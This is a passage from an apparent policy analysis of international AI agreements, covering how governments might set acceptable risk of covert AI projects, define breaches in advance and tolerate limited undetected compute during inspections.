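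A government that thinks the alternative is an uncontrolled race might accept a 10 percent chance of a successful covert project, while one that expects the first country with such an AI to dominate the others might consider that reckless. Analysts can try to narrow the estimate, but governments have to decide how much of the remaining risk to accept, and they would do better to decide before the first search, as part of the agreement. Daley's model agreement would have them define a significant breach and its consequences in advance. They could also agree on how much undetected compute they would tolerate, so that a clean result would not start an argument about whether the inspectors had looked hard enough.
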